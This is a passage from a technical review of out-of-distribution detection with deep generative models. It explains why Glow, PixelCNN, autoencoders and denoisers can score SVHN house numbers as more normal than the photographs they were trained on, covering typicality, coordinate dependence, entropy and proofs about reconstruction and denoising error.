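Changing the training set altered the negative log-likelihood of house numbers by only 0.08 bits per dimension, and they remained the most likely images by more than one bit per dimension. Each model assigned somewhat higher likelihood to the kind of photograph it was trained on. This was enough to reverse the ranking of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, whose likelihoods were close, but not to overcome the large difference in complexity between photographs and house numbers.

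But the data must still contain the regularity that the model uses. An autoregressive model that fitted uniform random noise perfectly would assign every pixel value a probability of 1/256. Every image would then have a negative log-likelihood of 8 bits per dimension, so smooth images would be no more likely than others. All the retraining experiments used natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so they show only that the effect persists when one set of photographs is replaced with another.

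The method of estimating density is the hardest of the three to isolate. Lu and colleagues argue that a trained network has no single correct density, and that researchers should treat the network and the estimator separately. This distinction matters for DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which were not trained with a likelihood. It can't account for the high scores that Glow and PixelCNN++ give to house numbers, because the score is the likelihood that both models were trained to maximise. Lu and colleagues' main comparison also changes the network and the estimator together, so either could cause the weaker correlations for I-JEPA and DINOv2.

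## Proofs about what likelihood can and cannot show

The models in these experiments only approximate the distribution of their training images. If a perfect density model would give house numbers low likelihood, better training could in principle end the inversion. Otherwise, the problem is using density as the score. Nobody can train a perfect model of photographs to check, so researchers have turned to proofs.

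Even a perfect model of the data fails to detect some outliers, as a Gaussian example shows. Researchers disagree about whether images of house numbers are outliers of this kind for a model trained on photographs.

### Dense regions that samples never reach

Consider a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

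The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin, but its samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the origin, because a sample's squared length is the sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each. Few samples are more than 2 units nearer or farther. The log-density is 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

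Samples rarely fall near the origin because so little volume is there. The volume of a thin shell grows as the 3,071st power of its radius. Halving the radius from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the density by a factor of about $e^{1152}$ but shrinks the shell's volume by a factor of about $e^{2129}$. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within 50 units of the origin. A density threshold would accept a point there, even though the model is exactly right.

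In their typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that deep generative models behave similarly. For a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, a point belongs to the typical set if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,d - \|x\|^2/\sigma^2\,\right| \le \epsilon.$$

An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a model trained on FashionMNIST, yet nobody had seen the model generate one.

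Glow does not exactly match the Gaussian picture, which predicts that the latent codes of house numbers lie nearer the origin than those of photographs. In Glow, they lie slightly farther from it.

Still, Glow can give house numbers high density and almost never generate them. For any two densities $p$ and $q$, a sample from $p$ has a ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ of at least $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. Let $p$ be the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and $q$ the one trained on SVHN. An average house number takes about 1,020 fewer bits under $q$ than under $p$, so its ratio is about $2^{1020}$. The CIFAR-10 model therefore generates images with ratios that high with probability at most $2^{-1020}$, even though it gives a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph.

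Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. In a small version of their example, the normal data are sequences of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Nearly every sequence has about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set. But it is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The Gaussian has the same problem, since the smallest region that holds 99% of its probability is a solid ball that includes the origin.

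*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that typicality also depends on which feature one measures. The origin has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, as one expects of a sample. A vector of 3,072 ones has a typical length, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations too high.

### Similar mean, smaller variance

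The variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues also covers correlated pixels. If the two sources share an average image and a second-order expansion around it is accurate, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_{\text{out}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at that image and the $\Sigma$ matrices are the covariances of the two sources. The right-hand side is positive if the log-density curves downwards in every direction and the outliers vary less in every direction.

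These assumptions are demanding, since the expansion must hold across the full spread of both datasets, not just near the average image. The curvature is also hard to analyse for a general flow, so Nalisnick and colleagues restrict the theory to flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere. With a Gaussian latent distribution, the log-density of such a flow is a constant minus half the squared length of the latent vector, so it curves downwards wherever the flow is close to linear.

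Contrast alone would produce only a small likelihood gap. A model that treated pixels as independent Gaussians with CIFAR-10's average variance of 0.0626 would give SVHN, whose variance is 0.0502, a log-likelihood 0.14 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's. Glow's actual gap was 1.075. But the matrices also cover correlations, and in a model of photographs, differences between neighbouring pixels may reduce the likelihood far more than differences in overall brightness.

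Lower overall variance does not guarantee higher likelihood. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and it assigned SVHN lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 even though SVHN has lower overall variance. The expansion is exact in this case because a Gaussian's log-density is quadratic. SVHN images must therefore vary more than CIFAR-10 images, or have a different mean, in some directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary.

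### Density depends on the coordinates

An invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$ divides the density at each point by how much $f$ stretches volume there. This is the change-of-variables formula that flows use.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result in either set of coordinates, because $x$ and $z$ describe the same object. A density threshold does not meet this requirement.

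In one dimension, let $F(x)$ be the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value no greater than $x$. Its slope is $p(x)$. In the coordinate $z = F(x)$, the density is therefore $p(x)/p(x) = 1$ everywhere, and no point looks more unusual than any other. For example, if $p(x) = 2x$ between 0 and 1, then $F(x) = x^2$. Using $x^4$ as the coordinate instead reverses the ranking:

| Coordinate | Density at the point x = 0.1 | Density at the point x = 0.9 |
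|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

The same method flattens a density in many dimensions, by applying to each coordinate its cumulative distribution function given the earlier ones. Typicality fails here too, because every point has exactly the average log-density. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, changing just one coordinate can make the density equal any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. The new last coordinate is

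$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \ldots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \ldots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt.$$

Fixing the overall distribution in advance, as a flow does with its Gaussian latent space, does not remove the freedom to change which points have high density. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps the densities of any two points and leaves the distribution unchanged. The map flattens the density, rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points so that they change places, and then undoes the flattening. The rotation decreases to zero at the edge of the region, so the map is continuous. An inlier and an outlier can therefore swap status even though the model's density is still correct.

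Nobody warps pixels like this in practice, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, but cameras and image processing also apply transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. In their example using ordinary colour values, nearly all of an image's 15,625 pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is one shade of dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black colours fill 1,000 times as much volume of colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. A density threshold would flag only the dark grey, which has a density of 0.0001.

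The proofs show that density alone does not define an outlier, but they do not show that pixels are a bad choice of coordinates or that this choice causes the inversion. The inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN also occurs with PixelCNN, whose scores are probabilities of discrete images, and relabeling the images does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but argue that the choice of categories can be just as arbitrary.

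The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ of the normal density to an outlier density is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. A threshold on $p(x)$ alone lacks this property, because using one amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly, and outliers spread evenly in one set of coordinates may not be in another.

### Outliers that match the distribution of any score

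No score computed from a single input can detect every possible source of outliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score, even one computed from the exact density, some other source produces the same distribution of scores as the normal data, so the detector's AUROC against that source is 0.5. The proof works because a score reduces many dimensions to one number, and a source can change the data without changing that number.

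Their illustration uses a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. One outlier source moves every sample onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The outliers are obvious in a plot, but their log-densities have exactly the same distribution as those of the inliers. The typicality score also fails, because it depends only on the log-density.

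This result rules out a universal detector, so anyone claiming success has to specify the outliers. But it doesn't explain the inversion, in which likelihood does far worse than chance.

### Misestimation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the inversion to errors in the trained models. They consider it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. House numbers would then have zero density under that distribution, and a perfect model would separate the two datasets completely. This would hold under any change of coordinates, because a density of zero remains zero.

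A model can make this mistake and still score very well on the usual measures. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 outliers with a true probability of zero. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the outliers and spreads it evenly, each outlier has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each normal image. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make each outlier more probable than each normal image, and the model would generate an outlier only about once in 10,000 samples.

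A model can also misplace density because it is too simple. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, even though 0 is highly atypical of the data. Data in two tight groups around −1 and +1 would produce such a fit.

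Zhang and colleagues found some experimental support for misestimation. They trained a PixelCNN++ with an additional objective that lowered the likelihood of certain outliers, and its likelihood for normal images stayed high. Models can therefore fit photographs about equally well while giving outliers very different densities. Maximum-likelihood training does little to favor one such model over another, because it penalizes a model heavily for giving training images too little density but hardly at all for placing a tiny amount of probability elsewhere.

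Trained models also rank house numbers differently, so some of them must be wrong. Like Just and Ghosal's models, certain energy-based models, which learn a density without normalizing it directly, give such outliers lower likelihood, according to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020). The paper's experiments also indicate that these models' densities can be inaccurate away from the training data, so a correct ranking is weak evidence of a correct density.

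Zhang and colleagues' argument against the typical-set explanation is less convincing. They note that it requires some overlap between the two sources, and prove that no detector can be perfect when sources overlap. But the unavoidable error may be negligible. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions overlaps everywhere with a narrow Gaussian at its centre, yet measuring the distance from the centre separates their samples almost perfectly.

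Zhang and colleagues admit that it is impossible to test whether the distributions of photographs and house numbers overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers a positive density, though it might be extremely small.

### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity for the average log-likelihood of outliers from a source $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$:

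$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}(Q).$$

The divergence measures how badly the model describes the outliers. The entropy $\mathbb{H}(Q)$ measures how unpredictable the outliers are, regardless of the model. If house numbers have much lower entropy than photographs, they can score higher despite a larger divergence.

Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow results bound both the entropy and the divergence. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the source, so SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, the average under the model trained on SVHN. The model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, so at least 0.332 of that is divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. Even with this mismatch, SVHN's total is well below the 3.464 bits per dimension that the same model averaged on CIFAR-10 images.

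Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood than normal images without scoring higher in most individual comparisons. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore apply Chebyshev's inequality to the log-likelihood of a random outlier minus that of a random normal image. If this difference has a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the outlier scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. When $\mu$ is four times $\sigma$, the AUROC for detection by low likelihood is at most 0.0625.

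Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, raised the entropy of house-number images by adding Gaussian noise. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, encoding noise of that size takes at least 3.40 bits per dimension under any model, close to the number Glow used for photographs. The increase in entropy therefore explains much of the change in AUROC. But the noise may also have increased the divergence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

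Low entropy in the outliers makes inversion possible but does not guarantee it. Just and Ghosal's Gaussian ranked the same house numbers correctly because its divergence from them was large enough to outweigh their low entropy.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) attribute the inversion to low local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image and stay in the same dense region. Suppose a model places a probability of $10^{-100}$ in a thin sheet and spreads the rest as a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in 1,000 directions and 0.1 in the other 2,072. The density at the sheet's centre is $10^{1972}$ times the Gaussian's peak density, because the sheet's probability is concentrated in such a small volume. The model would practically never generate points from the sheet, yet it would assign them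 extremely high likelihood.

This account is close to the entropy account, since the entropy of a sheet falls as it gets thinner. But entropy describes a whole source of outliers, whereas local dimension describes the density around one image, which is usually all a detector has. In the limit, the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density in the full pixel space, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity no longer applies directly. They cite a flow confined to such a surface that, after training on FashionMNIST, correctly gave MNIST lower likelihood.

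### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations differ on whether a perfect model of photographs would still score house numbers higher. If photographs and house numbers don't overlap, the divergence of house numbers from the model is infinite, and their low entropy can't make up for it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this and, because trained models don't behave that way, concede that poor model fit may be part of the problem. If the two do overlap, entropy could cause an inversion even in a perfect model.

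For a trained flow, the accounts are largely consistent. The flow's density is positive everywhere, so it always assigns some probability to house numbers, whether or not the true source does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth images occupy a much smaller volume than textured ones because far fewer combinations of pixels produce them. A small volume means low entropy, and even a tiny misplaced probability can produce a high density there. The model never generates house numbers because that probability is so small.

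None of this explains why training places even that much probability on house numbers but far less on random noise. The experiments on local prediction give a better explanation, which is that a model that has learned to predict neighbouring pixels in photographs can also predict them in house numbers.

### Worse models that detect better

Li and colleagues argue that a better density model need not be a better detector, because it estimates only how probable an input is under the normal source. Detecting outliers requires judging whether another source is more likely to have produced the input, which depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{outlier})/p(x)$.

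In their one-dimensional example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the mean towards minus infinity makes the model fit the normal data much worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then ranks larger values as more novel. The AUROC rises only because the outliers lie to the right of the normal data. If the outliers had mean −2, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

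Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a Gaussian mixture fitted to features that an image classifier, ResNet-50, extracts from ImageNet photographs. The mixture had one component per class, with a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the features vary. The model fitted new ImageNet photographs steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. Other outliers might not show the same trend, since they also found that the most useful feature directions differ between outlier sets.

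They also trained RealNVP models of various sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The models with the worst likelihood were poor detectors, but past a certain point, models with better likelihood had lower AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues had already produced such a case with a known true density. They treated a trained Glow as the true source and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model used 3.67 bits per dimension for new samples, against 3.45 for the true density. Yet it detected CelebA faces as outliers with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density, because its errors added more bits to the faces than to the samples. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that relevant outliers overlap with normal data, whereas Li and colleagues use such results to question density as a score.

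If outliers occur only where the true density is zero, the density identifies them all, so Li and colleagues go too far when they write that $p(x)$ in general reveals nothing about the ratio. Their criticism is stronger where the density is positive, because the density there also reflects distinctions unrelated to novelty. In their example, the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as about 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are normal. A detector meant to flag other species would work better if it modeled only the frequencies of dogs and cats, but choosing that coarser description requires knowing what should count as an outlier.

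## Proofs about reconstruction, denoising and class-conditional models

An autoencoder does not estimate a density, so proofs about density do not apply to it directly. Results about $p(x)$ alone also leave open questions about denoising error and class-conditional scores. Separate proofs cover these three kinds of detector, and their assumptions about the data differ greatly.

### Linear autoencoders and distant points

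Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The first $k$ directions define the flat $k$-dimensional subspace closest to the data, measured by total squared distance. A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices and add constants, solves the same problem. Its outputs also lie in a flat subspace, whose dimension is at most the length of the code.

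*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the result for a one-number code and any data distribution. At the lowest possible error, the weights point along the leading principal direction. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) explains that with longer codes, the weights span the principal subspace but need not match the individual directions. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) attributes this to a symmetry: the encoder can apply any invertible matrix to the code if the decoder undoes it. Reconstruction error depends only on the subspace, so the choice of matrix does not change a detector's scores.

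Suppose the normal data are the four points (3, 2), (2, 3), (−3, −2) and (−2, −3). Their variance is 12.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, so the best one-number code is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the decoder outputs that number for both coordinates.

| Input | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), a normal point | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), an outlier | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (100, 100), a distant outlier | (100, 100) | 0 |

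The other three normal points also have an error of 0.5. The detector therefore ranks the point (100, 100) as more normal than all of its training data.

Bouman and Heskes, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988, prove that such points exist in any number of dimensions. They start at the edge of the training data's projection onto the subspace and move outwards within the subspace. The reconstruction error stays at zero, while the distance from every training point grows without limit. The result still holds if the network has constants or several linear layers, because the constants only centre the data on their mean and the layers multiply out to a single matrix.

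Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far away an image can be. But a linear autoencoder also has blind spots between normal images. If $r(x) = x - g(f(x))$ is what the network fails to rebuild, then linearity gives

$$r\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{r(x) + r(y)}{2}.$$

A double exposure of two normal photographs therefore never has a higher squared error than the average of the two photographs' errors. A network that rebuilds both photographs perfectly also rebuilds the double exposure perfectly.

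Yamaç and colleagues prove a general version. If a linear autoencoder can output every point in several normal subspaces, it can output every point in their span, the smallest subspace that contains them all. If it reconstructs every point in the span perfectly, outliers in the span get the same zero error as normal data, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Yamaç and colleagues also prove when a short code loses what distinguishes the normal groups. They consider $M$ equally common groups that share some directions of variation and have others of their own, all at right angles. A linear autoencoder keeps the shared directions first whenever

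$$\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 > \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{M}.$$

With ten groups, a shared direction with variance 1 takes priority over one group's own direction with variance 5, because only a tenth of the data vary along that group's direction.

These theorems assume little about the data. The first holds for any dataset, including photographs, if training reaches the lowest possible error. The assumption that the network is linear is restrictive because image autoencoders almost never are.

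### Extending the result to ReLU networks

Bouman and Heskes show that a ReLU unit can leave the blind spot in place. They use normal points that lie exactly on a diagonal line, but the same construction works for the four points above. Let the encoder compute

$$c = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 3\right),$$

and let the decoder output $c - 3$ twice. The average of the two coordinates is never below −2.5 in the training data, so the unit is always active and the network gives the same reconstructions as before. No network with one ReLU unit as its code and a linear decoder can do better. Its outputs lie on a half-line, and PCA has already found the line closest to the data.

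The point (100, 100) again has zero error. In the other direction, the unit switches off, so the network rebuilds (−100, −100) as (−3, −3), with a squared error of 18,818. The blind spot therefore extends to infinity in only one direction.

For larger networks, the argument depends on a standard fact that *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) reviews. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region it acts as $x \mapsto Ax + b$ for some fixed $A$ and $b$. A straight path away from the data can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. If this last region begins at the edge of the data, as Bouman and Heskes suggest, the network keeps applying the map it learned for the normal points at that edge.

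This does not guarantee zero error far away. Along a direction $u$, the error stays bounded only if $Au = u$ exactly. If the map shrinks vectors along $u$ by 2% and the constant term is negligible, the squared error is 0.04 at a distance of 10 and 4 at a distance of 100. A normal point with an error of 0.5 would look more novel than the outlier at 10 but less novel than the one at 100. Bouman and Heskes acknowledge that the encoder and decoder may fail to match in this way. They offer linear behaviour beyond the data as a theory and give a proof only for the simple case.

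Image autoencoders with ReLU units meet the piecewise-linear condition up to their final layer, which is often a sigmoid that keeps the output within the valid pixel range. That bounded range also rules out infinitely long paths. For images, then, the proof identifies a way a network could reconstruct outliers well, but the evidence that trained networks do so comes from experiments, such as those in which Bouman and Heskes decoded artificial codes into digits.

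### What determines denoising error

Javid and colleagues prove a result about denoising error that holds for any two sources of data with finite variance. Let $p$ be the normal source and $q$ the outlier source, and let $x_t = ax + b\epsilon$ be a noisy input. The denoiser with the lowest squared error on normal data, $D_p(x_t)$, outputs the average of all the clean normal inputs that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability. Let $D_q$ be the corresponding denoiser for outliers. The difference between the average errors that $D_p$ makes on outliers and on normal data is

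$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_p(x_t)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p(x_t)\|^2 = (V_q - V_p) + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\|^2.$$

Here $V_p$ is the average error of the normal denoiser on normal data, and $V_q$ is the average error of the outlier denoiser on outliers. Their difference can be positive or negative, depending on which source is easier to denoise. The last term measures the mismatch between the two denoisers and can't be negative.

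The proof splits the error on an outlier into two parts:

$$x - D_p(x_t) = \big(x - D_q(x_t)\big) + \big(D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\big).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared parts and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $D_q(x_t)$ is by definition the average outlier given $x_t$, so the first part has mean zero given $x_t$. The squared parts average to $V_q$ and the mismatch, and subtracting $V_p$ gives the formula.

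This is easy to check with one-dimensional Gaussians. Let $a = b = 1$, and let the normal data and the outliers both have mean 0, with variance 1 for the normal data and 0.25 for the outliers.

1. The best denoiser for normal data halves the noisy value, because signal and noise contribute equally to it. The remaining error is $(x - \epsilon)/2$.
2. Its average square is $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$ for normal data and $(0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125$ for outliers, a gap of −0.1875.
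3. The best denoiser for outliers multiplies the noisy value by $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ and has an average squared error of 0.2. The difference in ease is therefore $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$.
4. The two denoisers differ by $0.3x_t$, and $x_t$ has variance 1.25 for outliers. The mismatch is $0.09 \times 1.25 = 0.1125$.
5. The two terms add up to $-0.3 + 0.1125 = -0.1875$, as they should.

The outliers get a lower average error although the denoiser is perfect for its own data. The score of an individual input, averaged over the noise, is $(x^2 + 1)/4$, so the detector simply ranks values near zero as more normal. Its AUROC is 0.295. Choosing another noise level would not help. If $v$ is the variance of the outliers, the gap is

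$$\frac{b^4}{(a^2 + b^2)^2}\,(v - 1),$$

which is negative at every noise level when $v$ is below 1.

Denoising error works better when the outliers are no easier to denoise than the normal data. Suppose the normal data have variance 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and the outliers have these variances swapped. Both are then equally hard to denoise with a denoiser fitted to them, but a denoiser fitted to the normal data has an average error 0.2925 higher on the outliers, entirely because of the mismatch.

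The decomposition resembles Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity for likelihood, in which outliers with low entropy can score well despite a large divergence. Both scores combine how unfamiliar the outliers are with how simple they are. For denoising error, however, the proof shows that inversion can occur even with perfect training.

### When the noise level matters

In another example from Javid and colleagues, the noise level determines whether denoising error is inverted. Normal data lie on two parallel sheets, and outliers lie on the plane halfway between them. In the simplest version, normal data are equally likely to be −1 or +1, and every outlier is 0. With $a = 1$, the ideal denoiser is $\tanh(x_t/b^2)$.

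Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so the denoiser averages the two possibilities and outputs a value near 0, which is far from the normal values but close to the outliers. Light noise leaves the sheet recognisable, and the denoiser moves outliers towards −1 or +1. The table gives the average squared error and the denoiser's uncertainty, which is the variance of the clean normal values that could have produced the noisy value.

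| Noise scale $b$ | Error, normal data | Error, outliers | Uncertainty, normal data | Uncertainty, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Javid and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is higher for outliers at every noise level in this model. The uncertainty is also proportional to how strongly the ideal denoiser's output reacts to small changes in its input, which is why they add a sensitivity score to DUO. But at the higher noise level the difference in uncertainty is only about 0.01, which would be of little practical use. The theorem also concerns the output of an ideal denoiser, whereas DUO measures features inside a trained one. Javid and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their analysis which features a network computes.

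### How well real denoisers fit the decomposition

The decomposition makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it applies to photographs and house numbers. It does assume an ideal denoiser, a single noise level and pixelwise squared error, so it doesn't cover LPIPS, the feature-based distance that Graham and colleagues used. It also describes average errors, and a difference in averages doesn't determine the AUROC.

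Javid and colleagues tested the ideal-denoiser assumption on their two strongly inverted pairs, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 against SVHN. They estimated both terms with trained denoisers and compared the sum with the observed gap. The sum and the gap differed by at most 1.3% at noise levels up to $b/a = 0.34$, and by at most 8.3% overall.

### A nearly perfect generative classifier that attacks can fool

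*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that a good generative classifier is not necessarily hard to fool in high dimensions. An attacker has to find an input that has high density and gets the wrong label with high confidence. Such inputs should fill only a small volume if the model is good, but in high dimensions nearly all inputs may lie close to that volume.

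An earlier study of data on concentric spheres showed that an attack can fool a classifier without changing the input's true probability. Fetaya and colleagues point out that a generative model might still detect such an attack by giving the altered input low likelihood. The two classes on the spheres also never overlapped, which makes the divergence between the data and an imperfect model infinite. Fetaya and colleagues therefore wanted an example in which the divergence is tiny in both directions. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is large if the model $q$ gives too little probability to real data, and the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is large if the model generates inputs that the real source $p$ rarely produces.

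Write $U(r, s)$ for the uniform distribution over all points in $d$ dimensions whose distance from the origin is between $r$ and $s$. The two classes are equally common, and the true distributions are

$$p(x \mid 0) = \lambda_1 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_1)\,U(1, 1+\Delta),$$
$$p(x \mid 1) = \lambda_2 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3).$$

The model matches the true distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it replaces the mixture with a single uniform distribution, $q(x \mid 0) = U(0, 1+\Delta)$.

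Take $\Delta = 0.1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, as for a CIFAR-10 image, with $\lambda_1 = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-9}$. The ball of radius 1 then makes up a fraction $1.1^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-127}$, of the volume of the ball of radius 1.1. The table shows how each class divides its probability among the regions:

| Distance from the origin | Class 0, true | Class 0, model | Class 1, true and model |
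|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-127}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 1 to 1.1 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Nearly all |

Almost half of all inputs belong to class 0 and lie at a distance between 1 and 1.1 from the origin, where the model labels them correctly and with complete confidence. The attacker moves such an input at most 0.1 straight towards the origin, so that it lands just inside the inner ball. Class 0 is still the correct label there with probability 99.9%, but the model gives odds of about $10^{118}$ to 1 in favour of class 1.

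The usual reject option for ambiguous inputs does not prevent this, because the model is confident. The usual density test fails too, because the move multiplies the model's density by about $10^{118}$. The new density under class 1 is also far higher than that of typical class 1 inputs, whose probability is spread over a much larger region.

The mistake hardly affects how well the model fits. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.00014 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at most 0.0000005, whereas Glow's average negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 photographs is more than 7,000 nats. The model badly underestimates class 0 in the inner ball, but only one class 0 input in a million falls there.

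### The role of dimension

The same construction would be useless in two dimensions, because the inner disc would cover 83% of the larger one. The model would place 83% of class 0 in a region that should hold a millionth of it, and anyone checking its samples would notice. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball takes up only about 0.00007 of the larger ball's volume.

Fetaya and colleagues prove that the construction works for any error limit $\epsilon$ on both divergences, any doubt $\delta$ about each label and any step $\Delta$, provided that some $\lambda_1$ satisfies

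$$\frac{(1/\delta - 1)^2}{R} < \lambda_1 < \frac{\epsilon}{\log R}, \qquad R = (1+\Delta)^d.$$

Here $R$ is the volume of the larger ball divided by that of the inner one. As $d$ grows, the left side shrinks exponentially while the right side shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$, so a suitable value always exists when $d$ is large enough. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.001 and $\Delta = 0.1$, 251 dimensions are enough, fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. At 3,072 dimensions, even a step of 0.01 works.

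Their formal statement guarantees success on more than a third of inputs, although the construction succeeds on almost half. They also rule out getting the result trivially, either by placing all the data within $\Delta$ of one another or by letting the densities depend on scattered points of zero volume.

### Limits of the counterexample

With the values above, a detector that also rejects unusually high likelihood would catch the attack, because the log-density rises by 272 nats. The attack still works if $\lambda_2$ is much smaller. With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-124}$, the model is still more than 99.9% confident in the wrong label, but the density rises only by a factor of about 1,400. For an image, that would be 0.003 bits per dimension, which is negligible compared with the differences between ordinary photographs.

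The main assumption concerns the data, and nobody has shown that real images satisfy it, though one part is plausible. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions also has a dense interior that samples almost never reach, and shrinking a sample by the same proportion, about 9%, raises its log-density by 267 nats. For CIFAR-10, moving a photograph 9% of the way towards the average image would change a typical pixel value by about 6 grey levels out of 255, mostly by lowering the contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues' graying experiments suggest that this would raise the photograph's likelihood.

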